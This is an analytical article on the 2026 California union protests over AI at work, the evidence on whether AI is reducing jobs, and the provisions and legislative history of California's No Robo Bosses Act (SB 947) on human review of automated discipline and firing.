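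Tajinder Singh, a security officer and union board member, said that security companies track guards throughout their shifts with mobile apps and cameras in their cars. "If you have a conversation in the car, they can listen to it," he said, comparing it to being in jail. He argued that guards who feel unsafe can't focus on keeping others safe. Singh named specific devices, so at least part of his account could be checked. But like Pillion's complaint about her hospital's software, it is one worker's account, and the article includes no reply from a security company.

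Richard Barnes, who works at the supermarket chain Safeway, said that grocery workers were mainly worried about the spread of self-checkout machines. A company could have installed these machines, or cameras, a decade ago without recent AI. The coalition also objected to software that landlords use to set rents and to cameras that read license plates. "AI" seems to have become a convenient name for wider grievances about who controls technology. That helps guards, cashiers and tenants form a coalition, but it also makes it harder to write one law that would satisfy them all.

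The coalition supported particular legislation, including the No Robo Bosses Act. Maria Noel Fernandez, who leads the South Bay chapter of the advocacy group Working Partnerships USA, said that people were worried about AI but did not know what to do about it, and that the coalition wanted to turn that worry into pressure on elected officials. San Jose's unions were already seeking guarantees against AI job cuts in their contract talks, and after pressure from labor groups, Santa Clara County was studying how its departments use AI.

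San Francisco had another labor rally on Labor Day, 7 September, but it was about democracy and the midterm elections. The city's AI protest had taken place three days earlier, on 4 September.

Union parades elsewhere also had other priorities. In Detroit, where thousands gathered, participants described the day's message as solidarity (Javed and Krotche, 2026, *Thousands march in Detroit's annual Labor Day parade*). Milwaukee's unions were worried about a labor shortage in the trades, county services and public schools, almost the opposite of the worry in the Wilmington invitation, and used their parade to call for young people to fill the jobs (Beiermeister and Gustafson, 2026, *Milwaukee Labor Day*).

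## Is AI already costing jobs?

There is little evidence that AI had reduced total employment in the United States by fall 2026. The evidence is stronger that employers were hiring fewer young people in occupations where AI can do much of the work, although economists disagree about how much of that decline AI caused. Whether the protesters were right therefore depends a good deal on whether they counted reduced hiring as lost jobs.

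### Four things people call job loss

A call center with 100 agents might buy a voice bot and lay off ten of them. It might lay off nobody but leave ten posts empty as people quit or retire, so ten fewer people are hired. It might use software to write up notes after each call, so that all 100 agents stay but spend their time differently. Or it might lose a big client, lay off ten agents and tell investors that AI had made the company more efficient.

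People describe all of these as AI taking jobs, but each would show up in different data:

| What happens | Where to look | What the data cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | Unemployment claims, layoff notices, payroll records | Why the employer made them |
| Jobs never opened | Job postings, hiring rates, employment by age | How many people the employer would otherwise have hired |
| Tasks automated within a job | Worker surveys, records of AI use | Whether the employer will later need fewer people |
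| Layoffs that employers blame on AI | Company announcements | Whether AI was the real reason |

Automation within jobs may be the most common of the four. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) estimates that about 90% of the yearly change in what workers do happens inside existing jobs. The labor economist Guy Berger also expects more disruption within roles than across them (*Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, 2026). Such changes can be unpleasant for workers, but they don't change employment figures.

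### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The best-known count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs and tallies the cuts US employers announce. Employers blamed AI for 112,713 cuts from January to July 2026, more than double the 54,836 in all of 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). By the end of November, the year's total of cuts blamed on AI was 142,393, or 21% of all announced cuts, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report on Challenger's figures by the Chinese financial news site 中财网.

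Employers blamed AI for a much smaller share of job cuts from August to October, when the unions held their protests, than earlier in the year or in November. They attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than 16 times the October number. Subtracting the November cuts and those up to July from the total through November leaves about 8,700 for August, September and October combined. That is 6% of all cuts announced in those three months, compared with 24% up to July and 28% in November. Employers are unlikely to have stopped automating in August and started again in November, so the count probably depends a lot on which large companies happen to announce a restructuring.

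One announcement can also cover several years of job cuts. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, their highest monthly total since at least 2012. Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of the firm behind the report, said insurers and consumer products makers were now citing AI, as technology companies were, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). That is some evidence that citing AI has spread to more industries, and perhaps that automation has too.

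The bigger problem is that Challenger records the reason an employer gives without checking it. A company with weak sales may prefer to tell investors that AI caused its layoffs, while another may automate a department and call it a reorganization to avoid bad publicity. The count could be too high or too low as a result. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that AI was not replacing workers en masse: "Simply put, we are not seeing that in the labor data."

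Total announced job cuts fell even as more employers blamed AI. Blumenfeld counted 692,510 from January to November, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. In California the total was 137,050, down 21%, and the November figure of 12,200 was 15% lower than a year earlier.

Announced job cuts fell by 21% in California, close to the national decrease of about 23% when government is excluded. The full national total fell further, mostly because announced government cuts fell by 92% after the mass federal layoffs of 2025. That drop explains more than half of the national decrease.

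California still had 20% of all announced cuts with only about 11% of the country's jobs, probably because technology companies announced more cuts than any other industry. But its total may include people who worked for Silicon Valley companies in other states, because Challenger seems to assign at least some cuts to a company's home state. Ohio, for example, led the country in November, when Cincinnati-based Procter & Gamble announced its cuts.

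These figures leave out hiring, resignations and unannounced layoffs, so they don't measure employment. The fall in California's announced cuts fits Bernick's statement that AI was having no significant overall effect on jobs in the state, but cannot confirm it. The national employment data also fit his statement. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October, and the government raised its figures for August and September by a combined 84,000, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). Unemployment was 4.1%.

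### What Yale found about occupations

Even if total employment is strong, particular occupations could be losing many jobs. The Budget Lab, a research center at Yale, looks for such losses by tracking the occupational mix, the share of all workers in each occupation. If customer service representatives went from three in every 100 workers to two, and nurses went from two to three, the mix would have changed by one percentage point. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the occupations whose work it does best should shrink.

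The Yale researchers first applied this method to the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, as they explained in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the change had begun before AI was widespread at work. The researchers also found no sign that changes in employment or unemployment were related to an occupation's exposure to AI.

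Their later updates reached much the same conclusion. In June 2026 they found only a modest effect on employment, similar to that of computers and the internet in their early years, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. Unemployed people from occupations highly exposed to AI were not taking longer to find work. An analysis on 14 October again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

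This is strong evidence against mass displacement so far. It is weaker evidence about people starting their careers, because an occupation can keep the same number of workers while employing fewer 23-year-olds and more 40-year-olds. According to McKinsey Quarterly, the Yale researchers described a growing divergence between younger and older graduates as consistent with early-career effects.

All such studies also depend on a measure of "exposure", usually a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* gives this as one reason the research remains inconclusive. A high score does not mean employers are using AI, and occupations with different scores can also differ in many other ways.

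### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best evidence for the unions comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly data on individual workers from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to follow people of different ages within the same occupation. The November 2025 version found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations. That estimate controls for changes at each firm, so a company that cut all its staff equally would not add to the gap.

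*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) updated the data to June and found no economy-wide displacement. However, the employment gap for young workers had grown from 15% in July 2025 to 19% by the same measure. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The 19% figure combines a fall in young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI with growth in the others. It doesn't mean that 19% of young workers in exposed occupations lost their jobs. The researchers divide occupations into five groups by exposure. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in each set of occupations at the start, there were now about 89 in the exposed occupations and 110 in the rest,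 and 89 is 19% less than 110.

Part of the gap could come from young people choosing different occupations. Suppose two groups of occupations each employ 100 young people, and ten who would have become programmers train as electricians instead. The programmers' group now employs 90, 18% fewer than the electricians' group, which employs 110, yet everyone has a job. The real groups differ in size and nobody knows how many people switched, but a relative gap can't be used to count the young people who are out of work because of AI.

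The gap seems to come mainly from reduced hiring, with little increase in people leaving their jobs. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people tend to use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where AI mostly complements workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found declines among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, and growth among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from practice. This fits the fact that language models learn mostly from text.

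The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. After they improved their data processing, their estimates that allow for changes in each firm's hiring still point in the same direction but depend more on technical choices. This weakens the most careful version of the result, because the 16% estimate from 2025 also allowed for those changes.

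Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in a government household survey and did not find it. They compared recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers, with older graduates, and with young people without a degree. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike or rise significantly relative to either group. Including people who said they wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but it still did not increase significantly in summer 2026.

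Both studies could be right. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a restaurant counts as employed in the household survey but adds to the gap in the payroll data. A survey can also miss a modest increase in a small group. Still, if AI had left many graduates without any job, Fairlie and Wu would probably have seen it.

Many of these young people would also be missing from the dashboard California published in June, because it uses unemployment insurance claims. People generally need recent earnings to qualify, so a graduate looking for a first job usually cannot claim.

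### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and the nonprofit RAISE US estimated in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier growth would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers said the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place".

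RAISE US started in June with more than $500 million for education and training, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*. Because the group exists to help workers adapt to AI, it has some reason to emphasize disruption. But the estimate uses simple arithmetic, so readers can judge it without trusting the group's motives.

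The estimate of 1.5 million jobs is the gap between projected and actual white-collar employment. Extending the growth from 2005 to 2019 to the present gives about 33.4 million jobs, compared with an actual 31.9 million. Nobody can count the missing jobs directly, because they exist only in the projection.

A small example shows how much depends on the line. Imagine an office that grew by two jobs a year, from 100 in 2014 to 110 in 2019. It hired heavily during the pandemic, reached 121 in 2022, and then shrank to 116 by 2026. The number of missing jobs depends on what one thinks would have happened otherwise:

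| Assumption | Expected jobs in 2026 | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| The growth of 2014–19 continued | 124 | 8 |
| The office kept growing by two jobs a year from its 2022 peak | 129 | 13 |
| The office stayed at its 2022 peak | 121 | 5 |
| Growth slowed to one job a year after 2019 | 117 | 1 |

The national shortfall also depends on how much growth is assumed. Measured against the April 2023 peak, with no growth after it, the shortfall is the 700,000 jobs actually lost. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) reports that core white-collar industries added an average of 49,000 jobs a month in the decade up to that peak. Measured against another three and a half years of growth at that rate, the shortfall would be around 2.8 million, assuming both sources count roughly the same jobs.

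The 2005–19 baseline is sensible because it leaves out the pandemic hiring boom and includes the recession after the 2008 financial crisis, so it does not assume a constantly strong economy. But it assumes that the growth of those years would have continued for seven more. Slower growth in the working-age population, for example, would lower expected employment for reasons unrelated to AI. The 1.5 million figure is therefore better evidence that something has changed in office work than of what changed.

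*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* also covers entry-level job postings, which could connect the shortfall to AI more directly. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while it barely changed in the broader economy. This decline is small. If 20% of postings had been entry-level, an 8% fall would bring the share to 18.4%. The exceptional hiring of 2021 and 2022 may also have raised the average.

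Job postings are also volatile. Revelio Labs found 29% fewer postings in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones in September 2026, but the gap had been 40% in July. The threat from AI is very unlikely to have shrunk that much in two months.

### Other explanations

The researchers behind the 1.5 million figure caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. Over-hiring best explains how the decline began, because white-collar employment peaked only five months after ChatGPT's release, too early for AI to have replaced many people. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) also notes that the decline started long before AI threatened wider job losses.

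Over-hiring explains less well why the decline has lasted so long. Companies should have resumed normal hiring once they had shed their surplus staff, but white-collar employment was still below its peak more than three years later. The payroll study raises a similar problem, because young workers in exposed occupations had already returned to about their pre-pandemic position relative to other young workers by November 2022, and the later decline took them below it.

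Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, making it more expensive for companies to borrow and expand. This probably hurt technology companies in particular. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the gap even after controlling for exposure to higher rates and after excluding technology firms, and the gap kept growing well after rates peaked.

Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation. According to McKinsey Quarterly, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimate that it explains much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates, because employers find it harder to train beginners remotely. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in summer 2026 was linked to whether an occupation allows remote work. The payroll study still finds a gap after controlling for remote work, so remote work may be only part of the explanation.

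AI could also reduce hiring without replacing any workers. An economist quoted by S&P Global (2025) did not believe AI was replacing many jobs yet, but thought companies' huge investments in it "might be displacing hiring". A company that spends its budget on computing has less left for salaries. Workers would still lose out because of AI, but hiring could recover if the investments had poor returns.

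Productivity figures do not establish whether AI is costing jobs either. White-collar industries kept increasing their output while employing fewer people, which could reflect successful automation or a correction after companies hired too many people in 2021. RBC's *Frozen job ladder* points out that the spread of computers and the internet raised annual productivity growth across the whole economy above 3%. The latest rate it cites is 0.8%, and RBC's economists think it is too early to say that AI has caused a structural break.

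### The case against restraint

In August 2025, Robert Atkinson argued against the AFL-CIO that even if AI displaces some workers, that alone does not justify the state slowing it down. Atkinson is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an industry-backed think tank. He said the AFL-CIO's efforts to limit productivity gains from AI "will only lead to slower wage and economic growth", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces*. He called the campaign "Luddite-inspired", after the English textile workers who destroyed machines in the 1810s, and wanted unions to press Congress for better programs for displaced workers instead.

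Atkinson gave elevator operators and gas station attendants as examples of jobs that machines had replaced. When a building no longer pays an elevator operator, its owner or tenants can spend the money on other things, which provides work for other people. Over decades, wages rise this way because a country cannot keep consuming more per worker unless its workers produce more. A rule requiring the building to keep its operator protects that job at everyone else's expense.

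Few economists would dispute that productivity growth has made workers richer in the long run, but it is less clear that workers will share in the gains from AI. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a report from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, measuring exposure to AI from records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for. They found no detectable change in employment in heavily exposed occupations, but real wage growth there fell by 6.7% after 2023. Edlich and Slok suggest that companies were keeping the gains. They estimate that 5.8 million workers lost $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each.

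This result is open to doubt. The payroll study found almost the opposite, that employment changed but base pay changed little. Edlich and Slok also found by far the largest effect among service workers and none among top earners, which is surprising for a technology used mainly for office work. Low-paid workers received unusually large raises just after the pandemic, so the later slowdown may partly reflect the end of those raises. Their study is at most a warning that higher productivity does not automatically bring higher pay within a few years.

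Atkinson's argument is also stronger against some union proposals than others. In Massachusetts, the Teamsters backed a bill requiring a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle. That would remove much of the savings from driverless cars, much like keeping the operator in the elevator. Most of the California bills would let employers automate as much as they liked. Having a person review a dismissal or notifying the state of a layoff would cost employers something, but probably too little to affect wage growth across the economy.

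### Who pays for the transition

The main reply to Atkinson is that the people automation harms are often not the people it benefits. Lorena Gonzalez warned that AI could become "our next NAFTA", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. NAFTA, a 1990s trade agreement, made it easier for manufacturers to move production to Mexico. Her comparison can hold even if AI does not make the country poorer, because cheaper imports can benefit most consumers slightly and still ruin a factory town.

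Berger does not expect persistent mass unemployment, but he still expects significant disruption, with falling wages and costly transitions for the workers affected, even if the effect on total employment is small. Low unemployment in 2030, for example, would therefore not prove that displaced workers had done well.

*Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, which supports Atkinson. But it also estimates that roughly 11 million workers (between six million and 16 million) may need to leave declining occupations. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the lower-paid two-fifths of jobs, while about 60% of the growth is in the higher-paid two-fifths. Only about one in seven of these workers could move into a growing job with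 little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of growing jobs require credentials or certifications.

The wide range of these projections shows how uncertain they are. If they are even roughly right, an office clerk can't just take one of the new jobs in health care or construction. She may have to spend months without pay earning a certificate, then start at the bottom of another occupation. Economists who add up the gains and losses across the country can easily miss this cost.

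Atkinson accepts part of this point, since he wants better programs for displaced workers. Newsom's order in May mostly focused on helping people after they lose their jobs, while the unions' bills would give workers more power beforehand. Retraining would need far more money than anyone has offered. The $500 million that RAISE US started with is large for a nonprofit, but it comes to about $45 for each of the 11 million workers in McKinsey's figure. Seth Harris, a former labor adviser to President Biden, argued that it was reasonable to try to reduce the risks despite the uncertainty, and that unions should bargain over AI as well as seek laws.

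Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, would instead use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in areas such as caregiving and education. "Tighter job markets give workers options," he wrote, according to Irwin and Brown. A displaced clerk would suffer less if several employers wanted to hire her. His plan would not require the state to slow automation, so Atkinson might object to it less, but it depends on the government collecting and spending the money.

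### Bernick's claim and the unions' claim

The Yale analyses and the national employment figures support Bernick's statement as a description of the overall job market in summer 2026, and employers rarely blamed AI for job cuts in those months. There is less evidence about California, because the main studies cover the whole country. The state has an unusually large technology industry, so it could be losing more jobs to AI than the national averages suggest.

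Finn's claim that companies were already displacing workers is too broad if he meant layoffs across the economy. It is more plausible for young people trying to enter occupations exposed to AI, such as customer service and software development. For them, the payroll study supports the unions more than it supports Bernick's advice to "get the skills", because beginners usually learn practical skills in the entry-level jobs that seem to be disappearing.

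That result is awkward for a union campaign because unions mostly represent people who already have jobs, and experienced workers have so far seen no comparable decline. The young people who may be losing out have no employer to bargain with, and a company's decision not to hire them doesn't appear in layoff reports.

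## Firing and discipline by software: the No Robo Bosses Act

The No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) limits how far employers may rely on software when disciplining or firing workers. It will not help young people who can't find a first job. Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and employers must comply from 1 July 2027. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), no other US state has a ban like the act's central one.

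### What the act covers

The act regulates automated decision systems (ADS). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), defines an ADS as any computational process that is derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI and that issues a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation. The output must assist or replace a person's discretionary decision, and the process must materially affect people.

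This definition covers much more than chatbots. Software that simply ranks warehouse workers by speed probably qualifies if managers use the ranking to decide whom to warn. Spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, calculators and databases do not count. A manager who looks up a worker's absences in a database is not using an ADS, but she probably is if software turns those absences into a reliability score.

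Private and public employers of any size have to comply, according to the law firm CDF Labor Law's alert *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). The University of California has to comply only if its regents agree. The act exempts systems that an employer needs to meet federal rules or contracts on aircraft development, national security, space or defense.

The act protects only employees, so it doesn't help a delivery driver who is a contractor if software suspends her account. The June 2026 version also protected independent contractors (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 947*, 2026) and covered "deactivation", the term app companies use for blocking a driver's account. The legislature later took contractors out and removed deactivation from the main rules.

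The act's main rules apply to discipline and termination, but not to hiring, pay, promotion or schedules. They may not cover one of the committee's examples of bad software, an AI camera system in a company's delivery vans. The system penalized drivers when other cars cut them off, which cost them bonuses. If losing a bonus counts as pay and not discipline, nobody would have to review the system's penalties. The act does not define discipline, so a driver could argue that losing a bonus qualifies.

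Three bans apply regardless of the decision an ADS is used for. Employers may not use one to break employment, safety or civil rights laws, or to infer an employee's protected status, such as race or disability. They also may not use one to "predict and take adverse action against" workers for exercising their legal rights.

The word "and" may weaken the last ban. The committee's summary of the June version has "or" instead. The committee also describes a product whose "Union Vulnerability Index" flags groups of workers who seem likely to organize. Under the final wording, an employer could apparently calculate such an index without breaking this clause if it took no action against anyone. Other labor laws might still forbid it.

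### Relying on software "solely" or "primarily"

The act does not define "solely" or "primarily". In ordinary English, an employer relies solely on an ADS if nothing else goes into the decision. The act bans this for discipline and firing, even if the employer notifies the worker. An employer relies primarily on an ADS if the output is the main basis for the decision but other things count too. The act allows this but imposes several duties on the employer.

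The employer must first direct a person to corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the output, or other information such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or fire the employee. CDF Labor Law told employers that a reviewer would need to go through evaluations, files, work product, peer reviews and interviews, but the act lists these only as examples.

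An employer that goes ahead must give the employee a written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must be a separate document, written plainly and in the language the employer normally uses with its staff. It must state that the employer relied primarily on an ADS, that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and that retaliation is illegal.

The notice must also include contact details for someone who can answer questions about the decision and about the employee's right to learn what data the system used. If the employee asks, the employer must provide a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data.

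### A slow worker in a warehouse

Suppose a warehouse expects its staff to pick 100 items an hour. Its software flags Ana, who averaged 82 over the past month.

If the software automatically sends a dismissal letter to anyone below 85, the company has relied solely on an ADS and broken the law, even if Ana's 82 is correct. The company can fire her for being slow, but not on the software's output alone.

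Suppose a manager fires Ana mainly because of the score. The company needs a reviewer, who might discover that her scanner was offline for several hours or that her shift leader kept giving her the heaviest items. The score would then be misleading, and the company could not use it. If her supervisor's evaluation and the work records support the score, the company can fire her and give her the notice. Ana can then ask for a description of her data, which might list her weekly rates and the dates they cover, but she has no right to the records themselves. The notice arrives with the decision, so the act gives her no chance to correct a mistake beforehand.

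In a third version, Ana has also had two written warnings for lateness, and her supervisor has complained about damaged stock. The manager considers all of this along with the score. The company may conclude that it did not rely primarily on the ADS. It would then not need a reviewer or have to give Ana a notice or description, so she might never learn that the score existed.

The last two versions are hard to distinguish. Perhaps the warnings alone would have led to a suspension, and the score turned it into a dismissal. One could ask which factor weighed most, or whether the company would have fired Ana without the score. These questions can have different answers, and the act does not specify which one to ask.

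### Enforcement and penalties

The state's Labor Commissioner can investigate, issue citations and sue, and public prosecutors can sue too. Ana could complain to the commissioner but could not sue under the act herself. An earlier version let workers sue for damages, according to the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), but the legislature removed that right. It also made it optional for the commissioner to enforce the rules.

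The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is small for a large company. Suppose a company fires 200 people a year mainly because of an ADS, and a proper review takes a manager two hours at $50 an hour. Reviewing every case would cost $20,000. Skipping the reviews would cost $100,000 in penalties if the state caught every case and counted each as one violation, but only $10,000 if it caught one in ten. So the penalty alone is a weak deterrent. Employers have more reason to fear the punitive damages, attorney's fees and court orders that the commissioner and prosecutors can also seek.

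The burden of proof helps workers more. Once the state shows that an employer used an ADS to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. In the third version of Ana's case, only the company knows how much weight it gave the score. If it kept no record of its reasons, it could have trouble meeting that burden.

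The clause shifts the burden when the employer used an ADS for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", wording apparently left over from the version that covered app drivers. That phrase omits termination, so an employer could argue that it has nothing to prove when it fires someone. A court may well reject this argument, because the same sentence later mentions termination.

### The veto of SB 7 and the narrower bill

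SB 7, the 2025 version of the act, passed the Assembly 45 to 17 and the Senate 28 to 9, according to the California Legislature's *SB 7*. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. In his veto message, included in the California Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), he agreed that unregulated use of automated decision systems could harm workers in certain cases, but he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools".

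Newsom also thought the restrictions were too broad. SB 7 would have stopped employers from using customer ratings as the main input to an ADS, and he thought these ratings could be a valuable way to reward good employees. He pointed out that forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency would partly cover firing and discipline, and he wanted to see how well they worked before adding a law.

CalChamber (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce, thanked Newsom for the veto and said business leaders stood ready to work on a "thoughtful, targeted approach". McNerney introduced a narrower bill the following February, and the legislature kept narrowing it until the end of August:

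| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947 in June 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to workers before an employer uses an ADS | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Notice to job applicants | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Customer ratings as the main input | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Independent contractors | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Worker's access to data | Copy of the last 12 months | Copy of the last 12 months | Description only |

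SB 7 would also have barred employers from collecting worker data for purposes they had not disclosed, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The final act has no such rule.

For workers who never face discipline, the biggest loss in SB 947 is the general notice. SB 7 would have required employers to tell them about an automated decision system (ADS) in advance. Under SB 947, an employee learns about the ADS only after her employer has relied primarily on it to discipline or fire her. Employers avoid having to send notices about software that might never affect anyone's job.

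Two other provisions disappeared after June. *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, 2026) promoted the bill partly as a ban on software that uses workers' personal information to predict what they will do. The June version still barred employers from basing employment decisions on such predictions, but the final act does not. The June version also required the human reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", which the final act replaces with a duty to corroborate.

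The new bill was weaker than SB 7 in some ways, but it added a rule against using an output that a reviewer cannot corroborate, which the committee lists among the differences between the two bills.

Dropping the general notice and the limit on customer ratings answered Newsom's first two objections. His third, that the state should wait for results from the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions, still applied in September 2026 because businesses did not have to follow those rules until January 2027. The committee's analysis quoted the first two objections in full and left out the third. Newsom signed anyway, so he seems to have cared more about the bill's breadth than about waiting, or to have felt more pressure from the unions than a year earlier.

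### The objections from business

The Chamber led a coalition against SB 947 that included Uber, Lyft, the California Hospital Association and the League of California Cities. The coalition warned that the bill would raise costs for consumers and employers and that any misstep would lead to "costly litigation for even the smallest of employers". SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, supported human involvement in principle but expected the bill to create a lot of paperwork.

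McNerney replied that the bill did not prohibit automated decision systems at work and only required a "human in the loop". He told Capitol Weekly that people can understand how a worker is productive "even if they miss certain metrics". This is a reasonable argument for human review, but it doesn't address the objection about cost.

The cost objection was stronger against earlier versions of the act. The final version does not let workers sue, and it requires review and notice only if an employer relies primarily on an automated decision system. It therefore requires little change from a restaurant owner who decides for herself whom to fire, and much more from a warehouse operator that disciplines thousands of people by score. But the warehouse workers also have the most to lose from a faulty system.

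A better objection is that the bill is vague. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Workday, complained to McNerney in August that the bill did not define when reliance becomes "primary" or what "materially impacts" means. Ana's third case supports this complaint. SHRM had raised a similar problem with the word "discipline" in SB 7, and the new act does not define that word either. A cautious employer can avoid much of the uncertainty by reviewing every case in which an ADS played a serious part, but that may be more than the act requires.

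The software companies mainly complained that the bill overlapped with other rules. California's civil rights rules have banned discrimination through automated decision systems since October 2025 and require employers to keep the relevant data for four years. The privacy agency's rules also cover firing, hiring, pay and promotion. The legislature was considering a third framework, AB 1018, at the same time. One dismissal could fall under all of them, with different definitions and standards for human review.

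The privacy rules, which are the closest to SB 947, apply when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. The agency had considered a wider definition that included software whose output was a "key factor" in a person's decision, but dropped it to simplify the rules for businesses and focus on riskier uses. The Business Software Alliance argued that SB 947 would reopen this question before anyone had tried the agency's narrower definition.

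That account of the history is fair, but it also shows why the unions wanted a law. Suppose a manager understands an ADS, checks other evidence and has the power to overrule it, yet still fires someone mainly because of the score. The privacy rules on automated decisions don't cover that firing because a person was really involved, but SB 947 does, so the employee gets a notice. The act also removes some of the duplication, since an employer that gives its notice need not give a substantially similar one under most other state laws, though the privacy rules are an exception.

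Supporters sometimes understated the existing law. The civil rights rules had already been in force for a year when Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, that there were "literally no rules of the road" for algorithmic management. Her claim is more defensible if she meant rules on whether a person has to check a decision that does not discriminate.

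Unions and their allies also cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a résumé website, to show that the problem was widespread. In that survey, 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and 20% of those, or 12% of all managers surveyed, let it make final decisions without human input. Those decisions included raises, so the share who let AI fire people could be much smaller.

State Senator Choi (2025) objected that SB 7 would let unions waive its rules in their contracts, and SB 947 has a similar clause. The contract must waive the act explicitly, cover pay and working conditions, and provide its own protection from management by algorithm. A union could replace the state's rules with ones that suit its workplace better. Non-union employers do not have this option, so the clause gives them a small reason to bargain.

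### Whether human review becomes a formality

In 2018, a lawyer for Amazon told federal labor officials that a company system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" over productivity, without input from supervisors. Amazon denied that it fired people automatically and said supervisors could override the process. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) quotes The Verge's 2019 report on the case and argues that California has now written that override into law.

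Under SB 947, an employer that relies primarily on an automated decision system cannot use its output until someone has corroborated it, so a dismissal does not go ahead if nobody acts. This protects workers more than giving supervisors the power to override the system, which would let a dismissal go ahead when a busy supervisor does nothing. But the difference disappears if the supervisor clicks "confirm" every time.

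Psychologists call the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid and some without. The aid was usually but not always right. People who had it missed more of the events it failed to flag than people working without it. They also followed its wrong recommendations when other, fully reliable instruments showed it was mistaken. A reviewer in Ana's warehouse could likewise trust the flag despite having her scanner records on the screen.

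A reviewer in a personnel office has more time than someone in a flight simulator and can call a supervisor. Later evidence is also mixed. For *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert, but people may still defer too much to both.

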